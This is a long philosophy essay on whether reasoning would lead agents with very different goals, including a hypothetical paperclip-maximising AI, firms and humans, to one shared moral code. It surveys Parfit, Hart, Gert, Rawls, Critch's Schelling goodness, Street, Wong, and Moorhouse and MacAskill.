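Susan Wolf, a commentator on the lectures, made a complaint of this kind. She thinks the three traditions express values that really do conflict, and sees no great loss if no single principle unites them. People might rationally prefer a rule against pushing anyone in front of a runaway train to save five others, even if the rule slightly raised their own chance of being killed, because they want control over what happens to their bodies. In that case, the rule everyone could choose would not be the one that saves the most lives. A consequentialist can answer that such control is part of what makes an outcome good. That restores the agreement, but which outcome is best then depends on the same question that divided the theories.

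The Triple Theory has a larger problem with agents like the paperclip maker. If it were alone on the first rock, it would not care about the other five, so if its reasons came from its desires, it could not rationally choose the rule that saves them. Parfit denies that reasons come from desires. He thinks we all have reason to care about suffering whether or not we do, and according to The New York Review of Books, the first part of *On What Matters* defends the objectivity of reasons before he turns to the three theories. The whole argument for convergence depends on that defence, since readers who reject it will see only three theories agreeing with each other. Readers who accept it have already granted most of what a rationalist wants.

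### Why good reasoners might still disagree

Realists such as David Brink and Richard Boyd argue that moral disagreement can persist even if reason leads to one morality, because people get ethics wrong for much the same reasons that they get other things wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their explanations. Some disagreements are only apparent, since two societies with different conditions may apply the same principle and reach opposite conclusions about polygamy. Boyd stresses that others stem from disagreement about ordinary facts. Self-interest also makes people resist conclusions that would condemn their own behaviour. A slave owner had a motive to reject abolitionist arguments, whereas nobody has a similar motive to reject a theory about the orbit of Mars. Prejudice and lack of imagination have similar effects. Brink adds that few people have reflected systematically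 enough to make their principles consistent with their judgments about particular cases.

These explanations are plausible for most public disputes. They are much less convincing for disputes among moral philosophers, as Sampson concedes on the realists' behalf in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. Philosophers have more time than almost anyone to check the facts, look for their own biases and imagine other people's lives, yet they still disagree about meat-eating and consequentialism. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that secular ethics was still at an early stage, because religious belief had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely and open disbelief by large numbers of people was very recent. That leaves room to hope for agreement but gives no particular reason to expect it.

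Sampson argues that the argument that moral disagreement undermines moral beliefs also undermines itself, because it relies on philosophical premises that experts dispute too. If Sampson is right, realists can keep believing in moral truths even while philosophers disagree. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, goes further and argues that moral claims could be true or false for everybody even if some disagreement about them is radical. One of the parties would still be wrong, so a failure to converge would not prove relativism. But neither Sampson nor Davis shows that reasoning will lead agents with different objectives to the same code.

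### What past agreement shows

Smith thought history provided that assurance. Disagreements over slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy once looked as hopeless as disagreements over abortion do now, and people resolved them partly through moral argument. He inferred that argument would keep producing agreement, and that moral truths discoverable by reason best explained its success. Michael Huemer, another realist, finds the same trend in attitudes to war, torture and colonisation, and thinks it has accelerated over the last two centuries.

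However, people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, cites a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it seemed to move. People at first reported very different movements, but their reports grew closer together when they had to give them in front of a group. The light was not moving, so the reports were not converging on any real movement. People usually suffer more for moral dissent than for an odd answer about a light, so the pressure to conform on moral questions is presumably stronger.

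Power and trade can have the same effect. Early Islamic states protected the rights of non-Muslims who paid a special tax. The tax gave non-Muslims a financial reason to convert, and the converts' descendants would have grown up with the new norms as their own. Danish rulers in the tenth century had political reasons to adopt Christianity because the Germans threatened them, and Scandinavian nobles could see how rich the Christians they met were. Sometimes people also value agreement itself. Hassan suggests that communities may settle on some moral views the way a football team settles on a shirt colour, where wearing the same colour matters more than which colour it is.

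Both argument and force helped end slavery. Abolitionists persuaded many people who had no slaves and nothing to gain, but the British navy also hunted slave ships, and slavery in the United States ended through a civil war. Force can explain why a practice stops without explaining why people come to think it wrong. But children who grew up after abolition may have absorbed the new view without hearing much argument for it. To use the case as evidence, Smith would have to show how much of the change came from argument, and whether the arguments were good.

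Smith largely agreed with Parfit that religious belief had held moral reasoning back. Sobel also points out that much of the historical argument that produced agreement relied on religious authority. If such arguments don't count as good reasoning, Smith has to leave out the agreement they produced, and he loses much of the evidence for his induction. Similarly, a realist who blames bias and self-interest for disagreement has to admit that they may have caused some of the agreement too.

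Brink and Huemer have a better argument, based on the direction in which moral views have changed. Brink observes that when people have reconsidered practices such as slavery with information and reflection, they have almost always moved from approval to disapproval. It would be a strange coincidence if conformity in one country, conquest in another and commerce in a third had all changed views in the same direction. Hassan replies that a common cause need not be a moral truth. Nietzsche, for example, thought that ideals of equality and compassion arose among the oppressed, as revenge on the powerful and protection against them. Such ideals would appeal to the weaker members of any unequal society, and could spread almost anywhere because the weak usually outnumber the strong.

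Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such an explanation defeats the realist's argument. That seems hasty, because people can invent a possible rival to nearly any good explanation. But the contractarian explanation is more than just possible. If most agents gain from protection and trade, their codes should grow more alike as they deal with one another more, whether or not anyone discovers a moral truth.

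Rules that protect those who cannot bargain would be better evidence for the rationalist. Workers could strike, and enslaved people sometimes revolted, so those in power may have extended rights to them partly out of self-interest. Animals can do neither, yet support for protecting them has grown in recent decades. Moral argument probably contributed to this, although sympathy would explain it too. Either way, the people who changed their minds were humans with similar feelings and often a shared moral vocabulary. Sobel argues that Smith needs cases in which sound arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree, and ultimately agents as different as we can imagine. Smith offers no such cases, and an agent like the paperclip maker would be more foreign to us than any human culture.

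## The view that only a small core of morality is shared

Someone who doubts that reasoning would ever lead the paperclip maker to human morality can still expect it to share a few rules with everyone else. On this middle view, moral codes share a small core, mainly some protection for people and their possessions, and vary widely outside it. Researchers can use field studies to check whether actual societies share such rules. Philosophers who defend the view mostly argue that societies could hardly do without these rules, because of facts that are true of all their members, whatever each one wants.

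### Hart's minimum

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) identified some of these facts by supposing they were false. If people had shells like giant land crabs, so that they could not injure one another, and drew their food from the air, rules against violence and rules of property would have no point. For people as they are, Hart thought these rules so basic that a legal system without them might as well have no rules at all. He called the need for them a "natural" necessity, which lasts only while people and their world stay much the same.

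Hart developed the idea in "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and called the result the minimum content of natural law. He assumed only that most people want to go on living, whereas older natural-law theories held that humans have a proper way of life. He started from survival because he was concerned with social arrangements for continued existence, "not with those of a suicide club". He combined the aim of survival with five truisms.

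| Fact about humans | What it gives them reason to have | When the reason would lapse |
|---|---|---|
| They can hurt and kill each other | Limits on violence | If they had armoured bodies or no means of attack |
| They are roughly equal, since even the strongest must sleep | Mutual restraint and compromise | If a few were immensely strong and needed little rest |
| Their altruism is limited | Rules of restraint | If they were angels, who would not need the rules, or devils, who would destroy at any cost to themselves |
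| Resources are limited | Some form of property, and ways to trade and make binding promises | If food were limitless |
| Their understanding and willpower are limited | Organised punishment | In very small, close-knit groups |

Hart insisted that these facts are reasons for having the rules, which is different from causing people to have them. Perhaps no society can keep up a moral code unless it feeds its infants in a certain way, but nobody's reason for adopting a code is that they were well fed. A cause that works through human psychology may have no effect on agents unlike us, but a reason applies to any agent that is in the same circumstances and wants to survive.

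### Which of the facts hold for other agents

Of Hart's conditions, scarcity applies most clearly to agents with different objectives. The paperclip maker wants unlimited matter, so it is short of resources in a way no human is, and the trader and the conservationist may both need the same forest. All three would benefit from some rule about who controls what. Hart adds that the rule need not establish individual ownership.

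Firms, states and AI systems are also vulnerable, though to different things than humans are, so they too have reason to want protection. A rival can ruin a firm, and an army can overrun a state. An AI system with copies in several data centres might survive the loss of any one of them but still depend entirely on electricity, so a rule against cutting the power might matter more to it than a rule against killing. More agents could agree on a general rule against destroying one another than on any particular list of forbidden acts, but they would then have to settle what counts as destruction.

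The paperclip maker has no altruism, yet it isn't one of Hart's devils, because it weighs what it would lose by its actions. Hart allowed that people keep rules from various motives, including a calculation that the sacrifice is worth it, so an agent like this can fit in as long as it would lose enough by breaking the rules. Better understanding would not remove the need for punishment, because although Hart's typical offender gives in to temptation against his own long-term interest, Hume's knave breaks a rule after correctly working out that he will gain by it.

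Rough equality is the fact least likely to hold. In *Laws and Morals*, Hart gives states as the counterexample. He says that for centuries their differences in strength made organised sanctions impossible and kept international law away from "vital" issues. If individuals were that unequal, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. The strong would gather followers, fight one another occasionally, and accept rules on whatever they were unwilling to fight over. Some rules would still be shared, but they might not include general protection from violence.

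Even where people are roughly equal, the rules need not protect everyone. A society with enough willing members to hold the others down can treat the killing of a slave as an offence against the owner's property. Hart accepted that such a society meets his minimum, although the people it left out would have "every moral reason to revolt". It would fall short only if its rules protected no one, not even the slave owners. His argument supports the claim that all lasting societies have a certain kind of rule, but it does not settle whom the rule protects.

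### Gert's ten rules and their exceptions

Bernard Gert, the philosopher behind the idea of morality as a public system, thought the common core protects every moral agent. His *How common morality relates to business and the professions* lists ten rules. Five forbid directly harming people by killing them, causing them pain, disabling them, or depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The other five tell people not to deceive or cheat, and to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty, meaning what their job or role requires. Breaking one of these five does not always hurt somebody, but harm follows when people generally ignore them. Gert also lists ideals, such as relieving pain, which morality encourages but does not require. A person can keep all ten rules even while asleep, but cannot relieve everyone's pain.

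Gert's argument for the rules, like Hart's, begins with what people are like. In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) says that common morality is for vulnerable and fallible beings. Gods would not need its protection, and infallible beings could manage with a statement of its purposes instead of rules. Gert holds that all rational persons want to avoid death, pain, disability and the loss of freedom or pleasure, unless they have some reason not to. He thinks that if they relied only on beliefs all rational persons share, and looked for a system all of them could accept, they would choose one that forbids causing these harms except in specified circumstances.

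A slave owner who seeks agreement only with other slave owners does not meet those conditions. This explains how Gert can say that morality protects every agent when many societies have denied it. But it also means that people *would* accept his code under certain conditions, and many have not accepted it. The paperclip maker raises a different difficulty because it may have no pains or pleasures. It could want protection from being destroyed or deceived but gain nothing from several of the other rules.

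None of the ten rules is absolute, and Gert describes a two-step test for exceptions. Someone considering breaking a rule first describes the act using only its morally relevant features, such as which harms it causes or prevents and whether there is an emergency. They then compare a situation in which everyone knows that this kind of violation is allowed with one in which everyone knows that it isn't. People who would break the rule but would not want everyone to know that such violations are allowed are making a special exception for themselves. Breaking a trivial promise in order to help an injured person easily passes the test.

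Gert denied that the test always yields one answer, even for people who are informed, impartial and rational. They may rank harms differently. Lowering a speed limit from 130 to 100 kilometres an hour takes a little freedom from millions of drivers and will probably prevent some deaths, but no fact determines how much lost freedom preventing a death is worth. They may disagree about whether the rules protect animals or foetuses. They may hold different, unverifiable beliefs about how people would behave if a kind of act were allowed. They may also interpret a rule differently, for instance by disagreeing about whether an act counts as killing or deceiving, though Gert traced these disputes to the other differences. According to a review of his book *Common Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that disagreement over hard cases need not reflect any intellectual or moral defect.

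This result helps the middle position, because permanent disputes no longer count against a shared core. Gert thought most moral questions are so uncontroversial that people don't notice answering them. In his decades on a hospital ethics committee, he found discussions more fruitful when everyone admitted that a hard case could have several acceptable solutions. His account only partly fits the trader and the conservationist. They may well rank freedom and clean rivers differently, but each also stands to gain from its own ranking, and Gert was describing impartial people.

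### The same principles for different reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could last when its citizens will always hold incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer, set out most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice for their basic institutions, each for reasons from their own outlook. One person supports freedom of conscience because he believes God wants faith to be free, and another because Kant or Mill convinced her that autonomy is valuable. A third has no systematic philosophy but thinks such freedoms usually outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

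Maritain and Sunstein also described agreements of this kind. Rawls distinguished them from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion, and where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win. Either side would have dropped toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls called such an arrangement a *modus vivendi*. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principles even if their own side came to dominate, because their beliefs support those principles.

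By that standard, the code that Hutchins's three agents negotiate is at least partly a truce. The conservationist believed in nonviolence from the start and might keep to it after gaining the upper hand. The paperclip maker accepted the ban on killing for what it got in return, so it would have no reason to keep the ban once it no longer needed the others.

Rawls excluded agents like that. He looked for consensus only among "reasonable" outlooks, whose holders are willing to propose and keep to fair terms, and accept what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why conscientious people disagree. This restriction gives him a much larger core than Hart's, one that includes equal basic liberties, but it means he has decided beforehand who takes part. In general, theorists seem able to find a large core among a few like-minded agents or a small one among many different agents.

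### What a very diverse population would answer

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, presents about the broadest possible version of the second option in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, an essay he posted on LessWrong on 28 February 2026. He asks what all plausible intelligent civilisations would say about right and wrong if they were all trying to give the same answer, rather than whether they actually agree.

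The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose you have to meet a friend in Paris tomorrow, the phone network is down, and you both know that you both know it. Critch expects you to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because that is the choice you would most expect your friend to expect. If ten strangers have to join you, you should be even more confident in that choice, since the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice. People who are more confident are more willing to make the trip, which gives everyone else more reason to make it.

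Critch turns this into an operation on questions. For any population *P* and multiple-choice question *Q*, he defines

*S*(*P*, *Q*) is the answer to *Q* that members of *P* would give most often if each answered separately and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer.

If someone asks whether Asia is big, you might wonder what to compare it with. But if you had to give the same answer as everyone else, you would say yes. Critch gets the "cosmic" version of a question by letting *P* be the whole range of plausible civilisations. He applies it mainly to pro tanto questions with two possible answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", where "bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan. An act is *Schelling-good* if these civilisations would converge on the answer "good".

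Alien civilisations share only what a civilisation needs to survive and grow, and the ability to think about one another's thinking. They have no common landmark like the Eiffel Tower, so Critch uses simple arguments instead. If there is a short, general argument for one answer and only contrived ones for the other, many respondents will notice the difference and expect others to notice it too, which gives them a further reason to choose the first answer.

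His main example is stealing. He defines it, roughly, as taking resources without permission from an agent capable of coordinating with others, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. (This leaves out stable predation, since the prey's losses are predictable.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Any civilisation has to make plans, and plans need resources that stay where agents expect them to be. So it is easy to see why a civilisation would have a norm against stealing.
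2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly holds stealing to be good. All its parts would have to keep guarding their supplies against all the others. Even a commune has expectations about who may use what.
3. Respondents can easily see this asymmetry and expect others to see it.
4. So "bad" is the answer they would converge on.

Critch uses the same reasoning to argue that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good. He gives extra weight to norms that work at every scale, between groups as well as within them, because such norms should help civilisations grow and so produce more respondents.

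Simple arguments can mislead, though. Critch imagines that 10 per cent of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason too difficult for us. If asked directly, 80 per cent would say "good", but we would see only the simple reasons and might guess that everyone would converge on "bad".

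### Recognising, endorsing and following

Being able to predict the answer does not commit anyone to acting on it. Critch distinguishes three attitudes to a norm:

- An agent *recognises* the norm if it can tell that this is the answer the population would converge on.
- It *endorses* the norm if it tells others that the norm is good.
- It *adheres* to the norm if it makes some real effort to act accordingly.

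In some communities where Critch grew up, everyone knew that "bad" was the answer that would match other people's when asked about premarital sex, yet most people were having it. A civilisation of thieves could recognise that stealing is Schelling-bad, and perhaps even preach against it, and still steal. A norm could in principle be the Schelling answer even if 99 per cent of the population had no norm on the subject, provided the argument for it was easy enough to find.

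Critch does not expect agreement on exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. Questions tied to human biology are also much harder than questions about killing and lying, because any intelligent being presumably knows the difference between alive and dead, or true and false. He speculates that the cosmic answer is that punishing a man for loving another man is bad. But the question involves sex and maleness, which other civilisations may not have, so any argument would be longer and fewer respondents would expect others to find it.

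### Whether the core has any content

Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but "murder" already means something like wrongful killing. If the shared core is only that wrongful killing is wrong, two societies could both accept it and disagree about every actual killing. Critch considers a version of this objection, that stealing is easy to call bad if its definition mentions a lack of permission and upset expectations. He admits that he meant the basic argument to be barely more than trivial, and says the interesting part is how the respondents become more confident by reasoning about one another. But this doesn't answer the objection, because we may become surer that they would all say "bad" without learning anything more about which acts they would condemn.

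Gert's rules offer a better answer, because "do not kill" describes the act without calling it wrong. The rule implies that killing, unlike whistling, always needs a justification, and his test for exceptions excludes many justifications, including dislike of the victim. These requirements are not empty, because a society could reject them. Hart's slave owners did, because they thought that killing a slave needed no justification to the slave. But many societies have not accepted a rule that protects every agent. Nearly every society accepts a rule that leaves open whom it protects, though such a rule forbids much less. Hart's argument supports no more than a rule that protects at least the members whose cooperation a society needs.

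One commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* made the same point. A civilisation that robs outsiders would think Critch had combined two questions. If he asked them separately, it would expect everyone to agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from other groups is good. Critch replied that theft between groups is theft at a larger scale, where the groups are members of a larger system that could also break down. He suspected, though, that respondents who had to choose might rate robbing outsiders as better than robbing their own group. His reply works if the groups depend on each other enough to form a larger society. Hart's unequal states often did not, and the commenter noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales.

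### Whose answers these are

Nobody has met another civilisation, so Critch's readers have to imagine how one would answer, and they may give it their own opinions. Critch admits this danger and tries to avoid it by asking what norms a civilisation needs to function, instead of what aliens might value, and by looking for conclusions that go against local opinion. He offers one speculative example, that it is good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. But he also answers seven further questions, and every answer is one that a tolerant, cooperative reader would hope for, such as that respect between humans and AIs is good and that destroying another culture is bad. These answers may be right, but we would also expect them if he were projecting his own opinions.

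Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, described a civilisation that might not share the norm against stealing. Dai often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their computing resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. A civilisation might similarly consist of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence. Such a civilisation might think that asking permission wastes resources, or never think about stealing at all. Dai concluded that this norm depends on agents having different values and being unable to create perfectly loyal helpers.

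Critch answered that if one system constantly overrides another, it may be more accurate to count them as a single agent. This is a fair reply on the question of a common code, because agents with different objectives are the ones who cannot solve their problems in Dai's way. It helps Critch's larger claim less, because if such civilisations are numerous and large, they make up much of the population whose answers he is predicting.

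The answer also depends on which population a respondent has in mind. One commenter, a Parisian for most of their life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, but granted that the Eiffel Tower was the obvious choice for most people. They also put the puzzle to Google's Gemini, whose answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. To rely less on any one person's idea of the population, Critch suggests averaging what all its members think the population is, then repeating the process.

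Another commenter feared that this procedure would favour beings who consider only themselves. Suppose half the population is sociable and gives equal weight to sociable and solitary beings, while the solitary half gives all its weight to itself. The sociable beings' share of the weight falls from 50 to 25 per cent after one round, and to 12.5 per cent after two. Critch replied that civilisations grow better when their members take account of one another. That may be so, but the answer then depends on how much weight successful civilisations get and whose standard defines success.

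### Why an agent would follow the shared norms

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why anyone would want to act on cosmic Schelling answers. He would rather follow his own morality, all things considered. He suspected that the cosmic answer might even be that one should follow one's own morality, since the argument for that is simpler. Critch called this attitude healthy and claimed only that Schelling answers are worth considering. He accepts that one cannot infer what an agent ought to do from what the population would say. But he thinks most agents with goals have some reason to respect the shared norms, because doing so will make them easier to cooperate with and help them avoid making enemies.

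These contractarian reasons are weak for an agent that doesn't need partners. One commenter doubted that coordination norms extend to beings many orders of magnitude less powerful than oneself. Another thought the cosmic answer would permit exploiting sentient beings with no power at all. Critch disagreed, arguing that most beings would want insurance in case they became powerless later. Insurance appeals to agents that think they might need it, so this reply also depends on something like Hart's rough equality over time.

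Gert's theory has a similar gap. According to *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, McMaster University's notes on his book, he held that under certain conditions reason requires people to endorse morality, but only ever allows them to act morally. So a knave who praises the rules in public and breaks them in private need not be irrational.

Rawls faces less difficulty here because he doesn't need the shared principles to supply a motive. The believer and the Kantian each have their own reasons to respect freedom of conscience, which they had before anyone noticed the overlap. An agent with some moral outlook of its own may therefore have a reason to follow the core even when it has nothing to gain. The paperclip maker has no such outlook, so its only reasons to follow the core are those that others can create by trading with it or threatening it.

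## The view that different values lead to different moralities

Sceptics about convergence think that what an agent has moral reason to do depends on what it already values, so people who start with different values can end up with different moralities without any of them making a mistake. They see the paperclip maker as an extreme case of this. They can accept that most moral codes restrict violence and theft, but they deny that this overlap would grow into a single code if everybody knew more and thought harder.

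### Codes and ways of life

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known modern argument for this scepticism, the "argument from relativity", in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between classes within one society. Mackie thought that differences in ways of life explained this variation much more readily than the idea that objective values exist and most people perceive them badly. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living monogamously because they approve of it.

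Violence in the American South is a possible example. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence were more common among white southerners than among white northerners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders in places such as Scotland, where thieves were less likely to take cattle from somebody known for violent retaliation. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that this disagreement would probably survive better information and clearer thinking. Nobody has checked whether it would survive if both sides seriously tried to make their moral views consistent.

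A contractarian could explain the same case without any difference in basic values. Herders and townspeople both want their property to be safe, and where there is no sheriff, a reputation for revenge helps deter thieves. But people went on tolerating violence after they stopped herding. They seem to have kept the code because it had become part of their way of life, as Mackie would expect.

None of this shows that there are no moral truths. People might approve of monogamy out of habit even if monogamy is right, just as a child may believe in vaccination only because her parents do, even though vaccines work. Mackie's explanation supports only the weaker conclusion that we can account for the variation in moral codes without assuming any moral truths. That removes a possible piece of evidence for realism. The explanation would be a stronger argument against realism if it were part of a wider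 theory that also covered moral agreement and the origin of moral convictions. Moral truths would then have little left to explain, and Harman argued that we should not believe in moral facts if we don't need them to explain anything we observe.

A more direct argument against realism needs a premise connecting truth with agreement. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed that if something is true, people in favourable circumstances will come to agree on it. If he is right, disagreement between people in such circumstances counts against moral truth. Realists can avoid this conclusion by saying that we may be unable to discover moral truths, but few of them want to. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, describes this view as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

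Realists more often reply that scientists disagree too, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about what they are studying. Mackie anticipated this reply. He thought scientific disagreements came from speculation or inadequate evidence, whereas moral ones came from different ways of life. Whether the two kinds of disagreement differ in this way is an empirical question that is hard to settle. Philosophers have also long disagreed about free will and about whether numbers exist, and Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that these questions therefore have no answers. The comparison is a good defence of moral truth, but it gives much less support to convergence, because there may well be a correct theory of free will that philosophers never agree on.

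### An agent with nothing to correct

Mackie's argument concerns actual societies, whose members have often reflected very little. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that even perfect reflection need not lead different agents to the same morality. She holds that things are valuable because we value them, and that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from its own values and the facts.

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains the theory with Street's example of two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. Both come across a poisonous plant. The organism that values survival has a reason not to eat the plant, even if it doesn't know about the poison, and the other has a reason to eat it. Neither organism is wrong to value what it does, because it has no other values that could count against that one.

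A more complicated agent can make a mistake by getting the facts wrong, as the survivor would if it ate the plant, or by holding a value that conflicts with its other values. Street also thinks that some failures are so basic that the agent isn't valuing anything at all. Suppose Joe says that he must be home before midnight, knows that he can only do so by catching the last train, and sees no reason to catch it. Street would say that Joe hasn't really judged that he must be home. These requirements apply to every agent that values anything, but they don't determine what an agent should value.

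On Street's account, an agent could be fully coherent and still be appalling. She uses Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, is right about every relevant fact and has no values that conflict with his cruelty. Kantians such as Korsgaard deny that he could exist. Realists allow that he could exist but think he is wrong about what he has reason to do. Street holds that he has a reason to torture people. The rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from our own values, which we could not argue him into sharing.

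Actual tyrants are not much like this. They usually want to be admired, deceive themselves about their victims and care about a few people, so others can appeal to these attitudes when arguing with them. It is also harder than it looks to describe an eccentric whose values are coherent. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those he will have on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street defended the man. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she pointed out that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday he arranges to have the agonising operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it. Street can criticise that conflict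 without saying that his values are wrong in themselves. Her argument against convergence needs only one abhorrent agent without such conflicts, and nobody has shown that there couldn't be one.

Street also uses the eccentrics to argue against realists. If moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's values, she asks, why suppose that it matches ours rather than Caligula's, or those of someone who thinks only counting blades of grass matters? She compares believing that we are right to believing that we hold the winning ticket in an enormous lottery. But tickets in a fair lottery have equal chances because of how the draw works, and a realist can deny that cruelty and kindness are equally likely to be good. That seems reasonable, but it won't persuade Caligula, who can be just as confident that cruelty is more likely to be good.

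The British philosopher Timothy Williamson answers Street by allowing that two communities with different values may both be stating truths that don't depend on what they think. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), accepts this but thinks it leaves the underlying problem, which is about action. If one community's word "right" applies to acts that spare people and another's applies to acts that hurt them, each could learn the other's word, agree about which acts it applies to, and carry on as before. The communities would then agree on all the truths without sharing a moral code.

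Greif finds a gap in Street's theory that makes convergence look even less likely. Joe values his long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If he reasons from his health, he should give up smoking, and if he reasons from his enjoyment, he needn't care so much about a long life. Street says he should start with whichever value he holds more strongly, because it is more his own. Greif objects that someone who starts with the weaker value is still valuing something, though perhaps badly, so Street cannot derive this rule merely from what valuing is. If coherence allows one person to reach two different conclusions, we can hardly expect it to lead everyone to the same one.

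### More than one adequate morality

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), the American philosopher David Wong tries to avoid the conclusion that Caligula's morality is as good as anyone else's, without claiming that there is a single true morality. He thinks the function of morality is to enable people to cooperate and to help each person manage conflicting motives. Human needs and limits make some codes useless for these purposes. A code that required everybody to torture their neighbours, for example, would fail immediately. And because people are fairly self-interested, a morality will last among them only if it includes a duty to return the good that others do them.

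Wong thinks that more than one morality is adequate. One may put individual rights first, while another gives priority to relationships and the good of the community. Each gives up something that the other protects. Someone who understands both may feel what Wong calls moral ambivalence, the sense that people who choose differently are not simply making a mistake. Because such disagreements will last, he thinks an adequate morality should also value living peacefully with people who hold a different one.

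Gert would agree with much of this, since he too began with human needs and expected permanent disagreement. But he described one moral system that leaves some questions open, whereas Wong thinks there are several moralities and that an act can be wrong according to one and permissible according to another without either being mistaken. Wong's limits on these moralities also depend on human nature. Firms and AI systems have no childhood and may not need help with conflicting motives. They would still need to cooperate, so that requirement would still apply to a group like Hutchins's, but on its own it would allow more moralities than human nature does.

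Relativists have trouble explaining why people with different moralities disagree. If Jane means that eating meat breaks her standards and Eric means that it doesn't break his, they can both be right, and they no longer seem to disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a similar problem with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. People there use the word "right" to guide their decisions as we do, but their use of it follows certain duties, while ours is supposed to follow whatever produces the most happiness. Horgan and Timmons think we would really disagree with them about morality, even though our word and theirs track different properties. Their target was Boyd's form of realism, but relativists have to explain the disagreement too. Many borrow the non-cognitivists' answer that the disagreement is a clash of attitudes. That answer is enough for the purposes of cooperation,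 because two groups that share a river have to decide who may fish in it, whatever each of them means by "right".

### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Wong's moralities all have to work for people much as they are now. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask what would happen if people could reflect for far longer, with help from superintelligent AI. The essay comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

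People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things help with almost any goal. For example, a hedonist thinks a life goes well when it contains pleasant experiences, and a preference theorist thinks it goes well when the person gets what they want, but both want to cure malaria.

The hedonist and the preference theorist would disagree once they had cured the diseases and could redesign lives. The best life by the hedonist's standard might become one of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left. The preference theorist would see less and less value in a life as it approached that state. At present neither can do much beyond the improvements they both want, so their difference rarely matters.

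People also have reasons to hide their differences. Someone with unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others, and outward conformity often eventually changes what people believe. The Mormon Church had long defended polygamy, but the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation that Mormons should give up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. As with the people in Sherif's dark room, their agreement is weak evidence of what they would have concluded without the pressure.

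Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that moral progress is good evidence of convergence on the truth. People with modern values will think that history has been moving in the right direction, because it has been moving towards those values. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited economies that depended on human labour, in which case the trend could end once AI does that work.

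One argument for this view is that human moralities may look similar only because nobody has reflected very far. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot will be close together whatever directions they choose, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by ten degrees, the gap between them grows from less than two metres to about 17 miles. Technology could increase moral differences, since some people might stay much as they are while others enhanced their bodies or uploaded their minds, and they might all take advice from AI systems with different training.

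The image depends on nothing drawing the walkers together. If they could all see the same mountain and wanted to reach it, walking further would bring them closer together, even if they started far apart. Rationalists believe moral reflection works this way. The image therefore shows that agreement now is weak evidence of agreement later, but it gives no independent reason to expect divergence.

### With or without moral truth

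Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more general argument, which applies whether or not moral realism is true. Suppose first that it is true. People who reflected well would be more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth might seem strange or even alien to most of them, and require them to do things they had never wanted to do. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some would prefer not to find out what morality requires, much as people avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, everyone might learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people already accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

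AI advisers would help people correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want the advice. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it. Somebody who suspected that a few thousand years of reflection would persuade him to give strangers the money for his partner's birthday present would probably still buy the present. Explaining the reasons to him might not help either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

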